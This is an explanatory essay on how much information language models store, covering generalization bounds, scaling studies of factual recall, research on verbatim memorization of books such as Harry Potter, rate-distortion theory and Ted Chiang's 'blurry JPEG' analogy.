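where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. In their example, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and weights rounded to 3 bits. The bound is then about 1.8 nats per token, including 0.1 for the damage done by rounding. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the expected loss is at most 3.8, compared with almost 11 for random guessing. At 1 bit per parameter and without rounding, the formula gives only about 0.7 nats.

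Qiu and colleagues calculated such bounds for models that predict web text one character at a time. For a compute-optimal model with 247 million parameters, the bound guaranteed a gap of at most 0.26 nats per character, which implies a code of less than half a bit per parameter. For scale, random guessing among the 96 possible characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats. With the training text fixed at two billion characters, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. A bound based on 4-bit weights got worse over the same range because it counts four bits for every parameter, whether or not the parameter holds any information.

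Repeated training on the same 100 million tokens kept lowering the training loss, but the code grew fast enough to cancel the benefit. The bound was best after about one pass through the text.

The guarantee covers only how well the model would predict if the next token were drawn again after the same passages of training text. It doesn't cover passages on new subjects, the truth of what a model writes, or errors that build up over a long answer. The true generalization gap is also much smaller than these bounds when a model reads its text only once. The bounds can show that a model with a short description will generalize in this limited sense, but they don't explain why training finds such models.

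### A small share, but not a short list of rules

The low-information reading is right about proportions. In a two-part code for a trillion tokens of text, the learnable structure takes up about 3%, and the share shrinks as the text grows. By the two Chinchilla fits, structure would make up 1–2% of the code for Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, or 49 to 88 GB, for a model large enough to learn it all. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity measured on small models, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold less than 4 GB of this structure and the 70-billion one about 32 GB. The 405-billion one could hold all of it, since it has room for about 180 GB. The area method may overstate the amount of structure several times over, in which case the 70-billion model could hold all of it too.

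Eleven gigabytes of structure is substantial in absolute terms, equal to the plain text of about 11,000 books. That is hard to reconcile with Wolfram's suggestion that a few simple laws lie behind language. He could still be right, because these are estimates of what current networks learn with current training, and a stronger observer might find a much shorter description, as happened with rule 54.

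The estimates also count as structure anything that helps predict new text. This includes grammar and arithmetic, as well as the name of a country's capital, the plot of a famous play and the wording of a common licence notice, if they occur often enough. The total doesn't separate rules from frequently repeated facts.

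## Why facts take up space that skills do not

A model can learn both the method of long multiplication and the year a particular museum opened from text. Once it has learned the method, it can work out products it has never seen. It cannot derive the year by reasoning, so the year has to be in the weights or the prompt.

### Nine bits for a founding year

There are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another. A table of the answers, at 27 bits each, would take up about 270 megabytes, while the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page.

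No short set of instructions can produce the founding years of institutions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of Pine AI considers an institution that could have been founded at any time between 1500 and 2025. If about 500 years are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. Good reasoning can narrow the range, but ruling out half the years saves only one bit, and even a model that inferred the correct decade would still need 3.3 bits per institution for the year.

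### Seven tiers of obscurity

If reasoning can't supply such facts, the number a model knows should depend mainly on its size. Bojie Li tested this with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401, which were mostly easy because a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Another 557 came from Wikidata, many of which asked for founding years. A further 345 each named a computer scientist and asked for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li left out questions that a model could answer by calculation.

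The tiers were based on six models of increasing size, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question went into the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second didn't. The last tier was for questions that all six got wrong.

Li then tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.910).

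Extra reasoning raised accuracy only slightly, by an average of 2.3 points across 30 comparisons of a model with and without a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in the hardest tier. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it doesn't supply facts the model hasn't stored.

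Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total parameter count predicted accuracy better than their active parameter count did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), as expected if facts are spread across all the weights. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the active counts fall within a narrow range, which lowers R².

### The densing law

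On other tests, small models have improved quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

density = effective size ÷ actual size

The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family, trained on a trillion tokens, would need to get the same score. A 3-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion reference model has a density of 2. The researchers trained six reference models with at most 0.8 billion parameters each, and most did no better than guessing on the benchmarks. The researchers therefore estimated how the code length of correct answers falls as models get larger, then used larger public models to convert code length into scores.

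Across 29 open models tested on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model four months after Mistral's release. A later analysis of 51 models put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

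Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on Bojie Li's questions about obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month among models of equal size (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). If the same law held for obscure facts, accuracy should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The table compares his questions with four standard benchmarks, using developers' published scores. Its figure for his questions differs slightly because it covers only the 93 models.

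| Test | Models | R² with log of size | Gain per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 93 | 0.910 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.904 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.705 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.689 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.520 | 1.99 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. SimpleQA is the only other purely factual test in the table, and its result is based on ten models.

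A founding year takes nine bits of information, but the number of parameters needed to store those bits isn't fixed, so a better training method could in principle fit more facts into each parameter. But a model that already stores 2 bits per parameter in 8-bit weights could improve only by a factor of four at most. At one doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach that limit in seven months.

It is less obvious why factual recall didn't improve at all. If skills once took up a large share of the weights and later became more compact, models should have had more room for facts. Perhaps skills never took up much space, or developers filled the freed space with something else, such as more mathematics and code.

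### A replication and a changed estimate

Bojie Li's study attracted attention because it also estimated the undisclosed sizes of closed models. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems. The scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although Li wrote that it didn't. This favored small models, which guess more. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect answers, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion.

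Li replied that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without any review. He agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from the revised version, which doesn't penalize wrong answers and leaves out 89 flawed questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

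Refusals are another source of error, because the revised scoring counts "I don't know" as ignorance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its lower score may reflect more refusals rather than fewer stored facts.

The choice of questions probably raised the R² as well. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. Some of those questions were ambiguous, but the filter also favors questions on which accuracy rises with model size.

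The lack of improvement over time is better supported than the size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it by comparing models only within the same company or family, removing the models that had defined the tiers, and changing the scoring. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. Newer models refusing more often probably doesn't explain this, because the trend was nearly flat both under the original scoring, where refusals scored higher than wrong answers, and under the revised scoring, where they didn't.

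### Common patterns first, rare facts last

Pan, Wang and Li (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, offer a theory of which facts a model stores. In their Syntax-Knowledge model, every sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a way of expressing it. The rules of expression have a fixed number of parameters. The stock of knowledge keeps growing, and facts that already appear often are likely to appear again. After n − 1 sentences about K different facts, the probabilities for the next sentence are:

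- a fact already mentioned m times: (m − α) / (n − 1 + β)
- a new fact: (β + αK) / (n − 1 + β)

If α = 0.5, β = 1, and 100 sentences have covered ten facts, the next sentence has a 39% chance of repeating a fact mentioned 40 times, a 0.5% chance of repeating one mentioned once, and a 6% chance of introducing a new fact. Over time, this process produces a few very common facts and a long tail of rare ones.

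Pan and colleagues proved a limit on how far the best possible learner's code length exceeds the entropy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average excess per sentence after N sentences is at most proportional to

A / N^(1−α) + B / N

where A depends on the knowledge and B on the syntax. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much text makes the syntax term 100 times smaller but the knowledge term only 10 times smaller. The learner therefore masters grammar early, and most later progress comes from facts. The knowledge term has the same form as the penalty for limited data in the Chinchilla formula.

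Limited capacity also favors common facts, because a stored fact, like a spelling rule in a two-part code, saves bits each time it comes up. An ideal model would fill its capacity with the most frequent facts and store none below some frequency threshold, even if it had seen them many times.

A second scaling law follows from this. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to 1/i², and a model has room for the M most common facts. The remaining facts then have a combined frequency roughly proportional to 1/M. Doubling the model's capacity doubles M and halves the loss due to missing facts. Other distributions give other powers of M, so the smooth improvement with size could reflect how unevenly facts occur in text.

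The theorems describe ideal learners, but experiments with real networks gave similar results. Pan and colleagues trained models on invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent group, and larger models learned progressively rarer ones. Each model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency, which depended on its size, and gave wrong answers instead. When all the people appeared equally often, the loss didn't follow a power law but stayed almost flat until the models reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. Unequal frequencies therefore mattered for the smooth power-law curve, at least in data designed to fit the theory.

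### Rare facts in real training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how a fact's frequency in real training text affects a model's ability to recall it. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate how many documents supplied the fact, because only a third of those in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

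Questions with few matching documents might simply be harder, so the researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on the sampled questions that originally had many matching documents, so the documents themselves made a difference.

Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly as models grew. For questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² of 0.98). Extending that line to human accuracy gives more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the figure in the paper's introduction is a thousand times smaller. The larger figure is over five million times the size of the biggest BLOOM model, so it is best read as a sign of how slowly recall improves rather than as a forecast.

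Some facts about a famous subject can still be rare in text. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge without saying when it opened. In Bojie Li's test, models got the name right 73% of the time for the best-known group of Wikidata subjects, and the founding or opening year 47% of the time. For the most obscure group, the figures were 30% and 26%.

### The cost of storing Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* that memorizing Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters on facts such as "SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk" and measured how many facts each model could recall with at least 95% accuracy. The number rose in proportion to model size. They extrapolated from this trend to Wikidata's 15 billion facts, which works out to about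 67 parameters per fact.

If each parameter stores 2 bits, a nine-bit fact would need only four or five parameters. Many Wikidata facts contain more information (picking one person out of a million takes 20 bits), but that explains only part of the difference. Too little repetition in training may explain more of it. In a separate experiment on facts about companies, a model learned almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes over the data, and its capacity kept growing until about 1,000 passes. Most rare facts on the web don't appear nearly that often.

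Lu and colleagues also found that models may store facts they could have derived. In one experiment, a model learned both who runs each company and which company each person runs. This was as hard as learning the two kinds of fact about unrelated companies. This was also true when models learned the longitudes of two companies and the difference between them, which they could have found by subtraction. But models did save space on closely related attributes of one company, such as its type and the code for that type.

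These were mostly small models trained only on such facts, and they had to answer immediately. A large model that can write out intermediate steps could recall two longitudes and subtract them. Still, a model may use space to store an answer that it could work out from other facts.

### A small core that looks facts up

If facts take up most of the space, a model that left them out could be much smaller. Karpathy has proposed this for several years. In a post that Willison (2024) quotes, Karpathy says that models are so large because developers train them to memorize the internet, including the cryptographic hashes of common numbers. He would prefer training text that demonstrates thinking without so much incidental knowledge. Ordinary text mixes the two, so he expects that developers will need larger models to rewrite it before they can train smaller ones.

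Karpathy later called the goal a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability", as quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that in 20 years a billion parameters might be enough for a productive conversation. In *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, Gawronsky quotes him as saying that such a model would have to look up some facts, but "it knows that it doesn't know".

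Parts of this already work. The science scores in the table show that models can become much better at difficult questions without getting larger. Small models can also learn to decline questions they can't answer correctly. When GPT-4.1-mini failed to answer Bojie Li's hardest questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time instead of declining. For the small "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3–4%.

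Search helps most with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply and was highest on the rarest facts, the same pattern found in people who could read the source. Giving the models three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, though the search was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph for rare facts. These tests compared models from 2022 or earlier with and without search, so they don't establish whether a small model with search can now match a large one without it.

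The blogger Goedecke doubts that knowledge and reasoning can be separated cleanly. A model may be able to use a technique only because it has stored many examples of it, and removing the examples could remove the skill. He also cites research by Anthropic in which a small model represented only "dog", while a larger one also represented "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such broad concepts, it may need many parameters too. The densing law is evidence that skills can take up less space than they once did, but it doesn't show the minimum they need.

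The low-information reading therefore fits skills better than facts. In the Syntax-Knowledge model, the rules of expression stay the same size as the text grows, while the number of distinct facts keeps increasing. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much text contains about ten times as many facts. Even so, facts of this kind make up little of the text's information. At a generous 30 bits each, Wikidata's 15 billion facts would take up 56 GB, about 1% of the 4.5 TB that Llama 3's training text occupies after compression. Llama 3 8B has room for less than 4 GB, so it would have to leave out most of these facts even if it stored nothing else.

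## What models can recite word for word

Llama 3 8B is too small to store most of the facts in Wikidata, but a larger model from the same family can recite the first Harry Potter book almost from beginning to end. Researchers can measure verbatim recall most easily on base models with public weights, because they can see the probability of every token.

### The 50-token test

Researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens from a training text, using the first 50 (about 40 words) as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. In the older version of the test, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the passage counts as recalled only if all 50 match. This misses passages that a model would often reproduce when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*,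 Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the probability of the exact target by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. The model computes all of these in one pass through the passage, without generating any text.

The product of the 50 token probabilities is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of every token. Even at 90% per token, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as recalled if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric average of at least 87% per token. A probability of 0.1% corresponds to a code length of about 10 bits for the whole target. At 3.7 bits per token, the earlier figure for English stories, 50 tokens would take 185 bits, and the probability of an exact match would be about 10⁻⁵⁶. Coincidence is therefore a very poor explanation for a match, unless the passage is unusually predictable.

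To test a whole book, the researchers moved this 100-token window forward ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one recalled target. One successful window covers every character in its target, so coverage can be high even where many overlapping windows fail.

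### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 at random and the other 100 by hand, including many classics and bestsellers. The table gives coverage for seven of the books.

| Book | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
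|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 2.6% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 12.5% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 88.8% | 26.9% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.6% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% | 0.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 2.9% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

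For most of the 200 books, even Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage below 2%, and much of that was copyright notices and similar boilerplate. But its coverage exceeded 50% for 15 books, including all four Harry Potter volumes in the sample. The share of such books in Books3 as a whole is lower, because the researchers chose many of the 200 for their fame. On random passages from thousands of Books3 titles, the model recalled only about 0.6%, the highest rate of any model they tested.

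The three large Llama models have nearly the same number of parameters, so they should have about the same storage capacity. Yet coverage of *Ulysses* rose from 1.6% in the first generation to 76.1% in Llama 3.1. The increase must come from a change in training, such as a different mix of texts or a change in how many times the model was trained on each one.

The results also depend on the test's settings. For the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was 96.3% at the 0.1% threshold, 90.9% at 1% and 43.3% at 50%. Longer prompts uncover more memorized text, and increasing the context from 50 tokens to 800 raised the model's coverage of *Beloved* from 12.5% to nearly 80%. Extra context makes any text somewhat easier to predict, but not by enough to explain this increase. Apart from its copyright notice, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel published after the model was trained,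 had zero coverage at every prompt length.

### Whole books from their opening lines

Given the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Llama 3 70B generated a version of the entire book that closely resembled the original (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025, *Memorization*). The model generated 30 tokens at a time, and its own output gradually replaced the original text in the prompt. This tested whether the model would lose its place when continuing from its own output, which could happen even if it recalled every short passage of the book.

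Cooper and colleagues got a similar result with Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book, starting from the first few words of chapter one. In a word-by-word comparison, the output had a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

In the 50-token test, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Alice* was only 48.8%. Ma and colleagues used prompts ten times as long, which probably explains much of the difference. The Books3 copy of *Alice* may also include material besides the story, as the Books3 copy of *1984* does.

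### Popularity and the number of copies

Ma and colleagues also compared nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, using the number of Goodreads ratings as a measure of popularity. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 500 tokens at a time and compared the next 30 tokens it produced with the original text. Their main score was the number of words the two passages share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. *Alice*, with 413,400 ratings, had a perfect median score. Five of the nine books scored above 0.4. The other four scored below 0.2 and had at most two ratings each.

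Two of those four reached Project Gutenberg only after the model's training data ended, and the other two may not have been in the data either, so the comparison can't fully separate popularity from presence in the training data. Popularity was also associated with recall in a larger set of 32 books, and *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) had reported a similar link for earlier models.

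The number of copies online is a more likely cause than the number of readers. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 2.7% for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, an enormous bestseller, and 90.8% for *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill's 1859 essay. Anyone may republish Mill's essay, so the web probably contains far more complete copies of it. But Harry Potter is still in copyright, so legal free copies can't be the whole explanation.

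Quotations provide more direct evidence. The seven largest models in the study, from four developers, all recalled the same two parts of *Beloved*, which both contain famous lines that many websites repeat. Cooper and colleagues included Microsoft's Phi 4 because its developers hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books. It recalled almost nothing of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The exceptions, which Phi 4 had presumably learned elsewhere, were widely copied passages that Coates quotes, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

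None of these comparisons varied the number of copies while keeping the text the same, so they can't show how many copies a model must train on to recite a text.

### Allowing small differences

A passage fails the exact-match test if a single comma is misplaced. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) therefore allowed up to five token insertions, deletions or replacements per 50-token target in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They added up the probabilities of the qualifying continuations instead of using only that of the exact text. There are too many possible variants to check, so they searched for the most probable ones, which makes the totals lower bounds.

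For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the share of recalled Wikipedia passages rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 of the 4,324 recalled passages qualified only because the test allowed small differences. Most of these could not have matched exactly. The model was limited to its 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a single original token outside those 40 made an exact match impossible.

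The edits were mostly trivial. In one passage, the model put a space after a dash where the Books3 edition has none, and this variant had a probability of 77.7%. Other edits changed spelling or punctuation, perhaps because the training data included several editions of the novel. An exact-match test still counts such passages as not memorized.

### Recitation and prediction

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on large deduplicated datasets can produce exact completions through generalization alone. An exact match is therefore evidence of storage only if the model couldn't have produced similar new text as easily.

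Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared training texts with control texts, which are similar but appeared too late for the model to have seen them. They began with a deliberately bad test of memorization, asking the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat a passage given in the prompt. It succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of new ones. The model was copying from the prompt, so these results don't show whether its weights held the passages.

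One proposed test of memorization, which is closer to the compression argument, counts a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this test, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model they used, Llama 2 13B, was trained. The second prompt contained several words of the remark, so a short prompt can itself supply much of the information.

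The main experiment used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 passages from articles dated after that data ended. Each prompt had 50 tokens, and the model always output its most probable next token.

| Length of target | Training passages matched | Rate for new passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The last column is a slightly cautious estimate based on the control passages. With ten-token targets, about a quarter of the apparent recall could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, the model matched only one supposedly new passage, which turned out to contain older text. Cooper and colleagues criticize several earlier studies, including *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, for relying on short matches without controls.

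The researchers also used controls to set the threshold for the probability test, choosing it so that only about 0.1% of new passages would pass. A ten-token target had to have a probability of at least 95% to pass, but a 50-token target needed only about 1 in 110,000. After subtracting expected false positives, they counted 1.06% of training passages as memorized with short targets and 2.64% with long ones. The long targets produced fewer exact matches but better evidence of storage.

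For single books, the researchers used a newer book by the same author as the control. The control for *The Da Vinci Code*, which is in Books3, was *The Secret of Secrets*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They removed quotations of older texts from the new book and set the threshold at the probability of its most predictable remaining passage, which was about 10⁻²¹ for Llama 3.1 70B. The next table shows how much the result for *The Da Vinci Code* depends on what counts as recall.

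| Criterion for a 50-token target | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Exact text, probability of at least 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Exact text, 95% chance within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% |
| Up to five edits, 95% chance within 100,000 attempts | 18.7% |
| Exact text, more probable than any passage in the control | 68.5% |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a code length of about 70 bits. Someone who generated a thousand continuations a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing the exact text. But 70 bits is much less than the roughly 185 bits that 50 tokens of ordinary fiction would take. The weights can therefore contain a lot of information about a passage, but not enough for the model to recite it.

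The 68.5% figure depends on how well the two novels match. An author's style can change in 22 years, and one book provides only one most-predictable passage. But the result doesn't depend entirely on borderline cases, since 55.6% of the novel still qualified with a threshold 100,000 times higher. The method also gave a clear negative result for Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, which was in the training data but had only one passage that was more probable than everything in its control.

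According to Cooper and colleagues, Morris and colleagues are among those who conclude that exact completions are unreliable evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reject that conclusion, arguing that such work overlooks near-duplicates in the training data, so a supposedly new passage can closely match text the model was trained on. The experimental results are compatible, because Morris and colleagues trained small models on short web passages after removing duplicates, while the books that a large model recalls most thoroughly probably appeared many times in its training data.

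### The cost of storing a novel

Exact recall of a book takes little space. A novel of 600,000 characters has about 100,000 words. Gemma-4-31B encoded new English fiction at 0.73 bits per character, so an equally good predictor with 70 billion parameters would need roughly this much capacity to store the wording:

- novel: 600,000 × 0.73 bits ≈ 438,000 bits, or 55 kilobytes
- weights: 70 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 252 billion bits, or 31.5 GB
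- number of novels: 252 billion ÷ 438,000 ≈ 575,000

The model could hold that many novels only if it held nothing else. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage exceeded 50% for fifteen books, and fifteen novels of this length would take up less than a megabyte. If every book in Books3 were this long, the collection would need about 11 GB. The 0.6% that the model recalled would need about 66 MB, or 0.2% of its estimated capacity.

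By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B has room for about 66,000 novels, but its coverage of the first Harry Potter book is only 2.6%. Storing a book uses space that the model could use for something else. As with facts, a model with limited capacity tends to store the texts that occur most often, and a larger model has room for less common ones.

The 0.6% rate probably doesn't apply to all of the training data. At 3.7 bits per token, 0.6% of 15 trillion tokens is about 330 billion bits, more than the model's entire estimated capacity. The model could recall that much only if many of the recalled passages were copies of one another.

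## What approximate recall throws away

Llama 3.1 70B can recite a few famous books but can reproduce most of its training text only approximately, if at all. An approximate copy takes fewer bits than an exact one. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that also goes back to Claude Shannon, gives the largest possible saving for each level of error.

### Blurring a fair coin

Suppose someone wants to store a long record of fair coin flips. An exact copy takes one bit per flip. If the reader will accept a copy in which a fraction D of the flips are wrong, the smallest possible number of bits per flip is

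R(D) = 1 − H(D)

where H(D) = −D × log₂ D − (1 − D) × log₂(1 − D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. R is the rate and D is the distortion. At a distortion of 50% the rate is zero, because guessing does equally well.

A simple code saves space by dividing the flips into groups of three and storing only the side that came up more often in each group. The copy repeats that side three times. Three heads or three tails are reproduced exactly, and each of the other six combinations has one error, so 25% of the flips are wrong. Storing one flip in three exactly and guessing the rest takes the same space but gets 33% wrong. With much longer groups, the best codes that use this much space per flip approach an error rate of 17%.

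| Bits stored per flip | Wrong flips with the best code | Wrong flips when storing some exactly and guessing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 11% | 25% |
| 1/10 | 31.6% | 45% |
| 1/100 | 44.1% | 49.5% |
| 1/1,900 | 48.6% | 49.97% |

Accepting 11% errors halves the rate, but reducing it further soon makes the copy almost useless. Llama 3 8B has room for about 1/1,900 of the information in its training text, and at that rate the best code is barely better than guessing. The 405-billion-parameter model has room for 1/40, and the best code still gets 41% wrong.

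The coin stands for details in text that a model can't infer from grammar, subject or general knowledge, such as whether a character turns left or right. The calculation implies that a model that spread its capacity evenly would know practically nothing about any particular detail of this kind. It doesn't imply that half the words in a model's answers would be wrong, because the coin represents only these details.

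Real models recall some texts far better than that. Llama 3.1 70B can recite nearly all of the first Harry Potter book but very little of most other books. If the weights held an equally rough version of every book, the model could not recite any of them accurately, so storage must be selective.

Selective storage produces more wrong flips on average in the table, but training penalizes code length, not wrong guesses. A bit in the weights can shorten the code for a text by at most one bit, whether the model uses it for one detail or spreads it over many. Spreading therefore has no advantage, while storing a text that occurs a thousand times can save a thousand times as much as storing one that occurs once.

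### The same memory for more facts

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply the theory to facts with more than two possible answers. If K answers are equally likely, the lowest rate per fact is

R(D) = log₂ K − H(D) − D × log₂(K − 1)

and K = 2 gives the coin again. With ten possible answers, an exact fact takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If a learner has to spread those 160 bits evenly over 500 facts, it will get at least 65% of them wrong, although it has seen every one. With 2,000 facts the figure is 79%, and pure guessing gives 90%.

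The minimum error across all 5,000 possible questions, including ones the learner has never seen answered, still falls from 89.1% after 50 facts to 85.5% after 2,000. More data can therefore make a model more accurate on average but less reliable about each fact it has seen.

Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern by training LoRA adapters on Qwen and DeepSeek models to associate random names with digits. As the number of facts grew, the models made more mistakes about facts they had been trained on, though larger adapters delayed the rise in errors. The models started failing on reworded questions earlier than on questions in the original form. When many answers followed from a few base facts, the models could handle more questions before accuracy dropped. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the fact was missing from the training data. The researchers couldn't measure an adapter's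 memory in bits, so these experiments support the direction of the effect rather than the formula.

### Chiang's photocopier

The phrase "blurry JPEG" comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), an essay in *The New Yorker*. It begins with a German construction company that copied a floor plan in 2013. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The photocopier saved space by storing similar-looking patches of an image once and reusing them, and it had treated the three labels as similar enough to share one patch. The wrong numbers were printed sharply, without the smudging that would have warned a reader.

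Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose internet access and wants to keep the whole web on a server with 1% of the space it needs. A program could store statistical regularities instead of the words and answer questions with the gist. Chiang thinks ChatGPT resembles such a program, and that its factual errors are compression artefacts which, like the room labels, are plausible enough that only a comparison with the original reveals them. If a program has discarded 99% of a text, we should expect it to invent things when it reconstructs the text.

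Chiang also explains that people might overestimate such a program because "lossy compression looks smarter than lossless compression". A lossless version of ChatGPT would answer with exact quotations, and users would regard it as a slightly better search engine. Because ChatGPT rephrases, it resembles a student who has understood the material.

He used arithmetic as evidence that the understanding was an illusion. The best way to compress a million worked sums is to derive the rules of arithmetic, but GPT-3 had not done so. It could add and subtract two-digit numbers, yet only 10% of its answers were right with five-digit numbers, apparently because it didn't carry the one.

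That evidence is out of date. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in Anthropic's 4.5 family, solves more than 66% of the problems in two standard mathematics tests, one of them drawn from competitions. By Chiang's reasoning, a model that solves new problems this well has learned something closer to rules than to a blurry copy of its training text.

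Large models can reproduce whole books word for word, so he was also wrong to assume that the exact words are always gone. A JPEG loses detail across the whole picture, while a language model keeps some passages perfectly and almost nothing specific about others.

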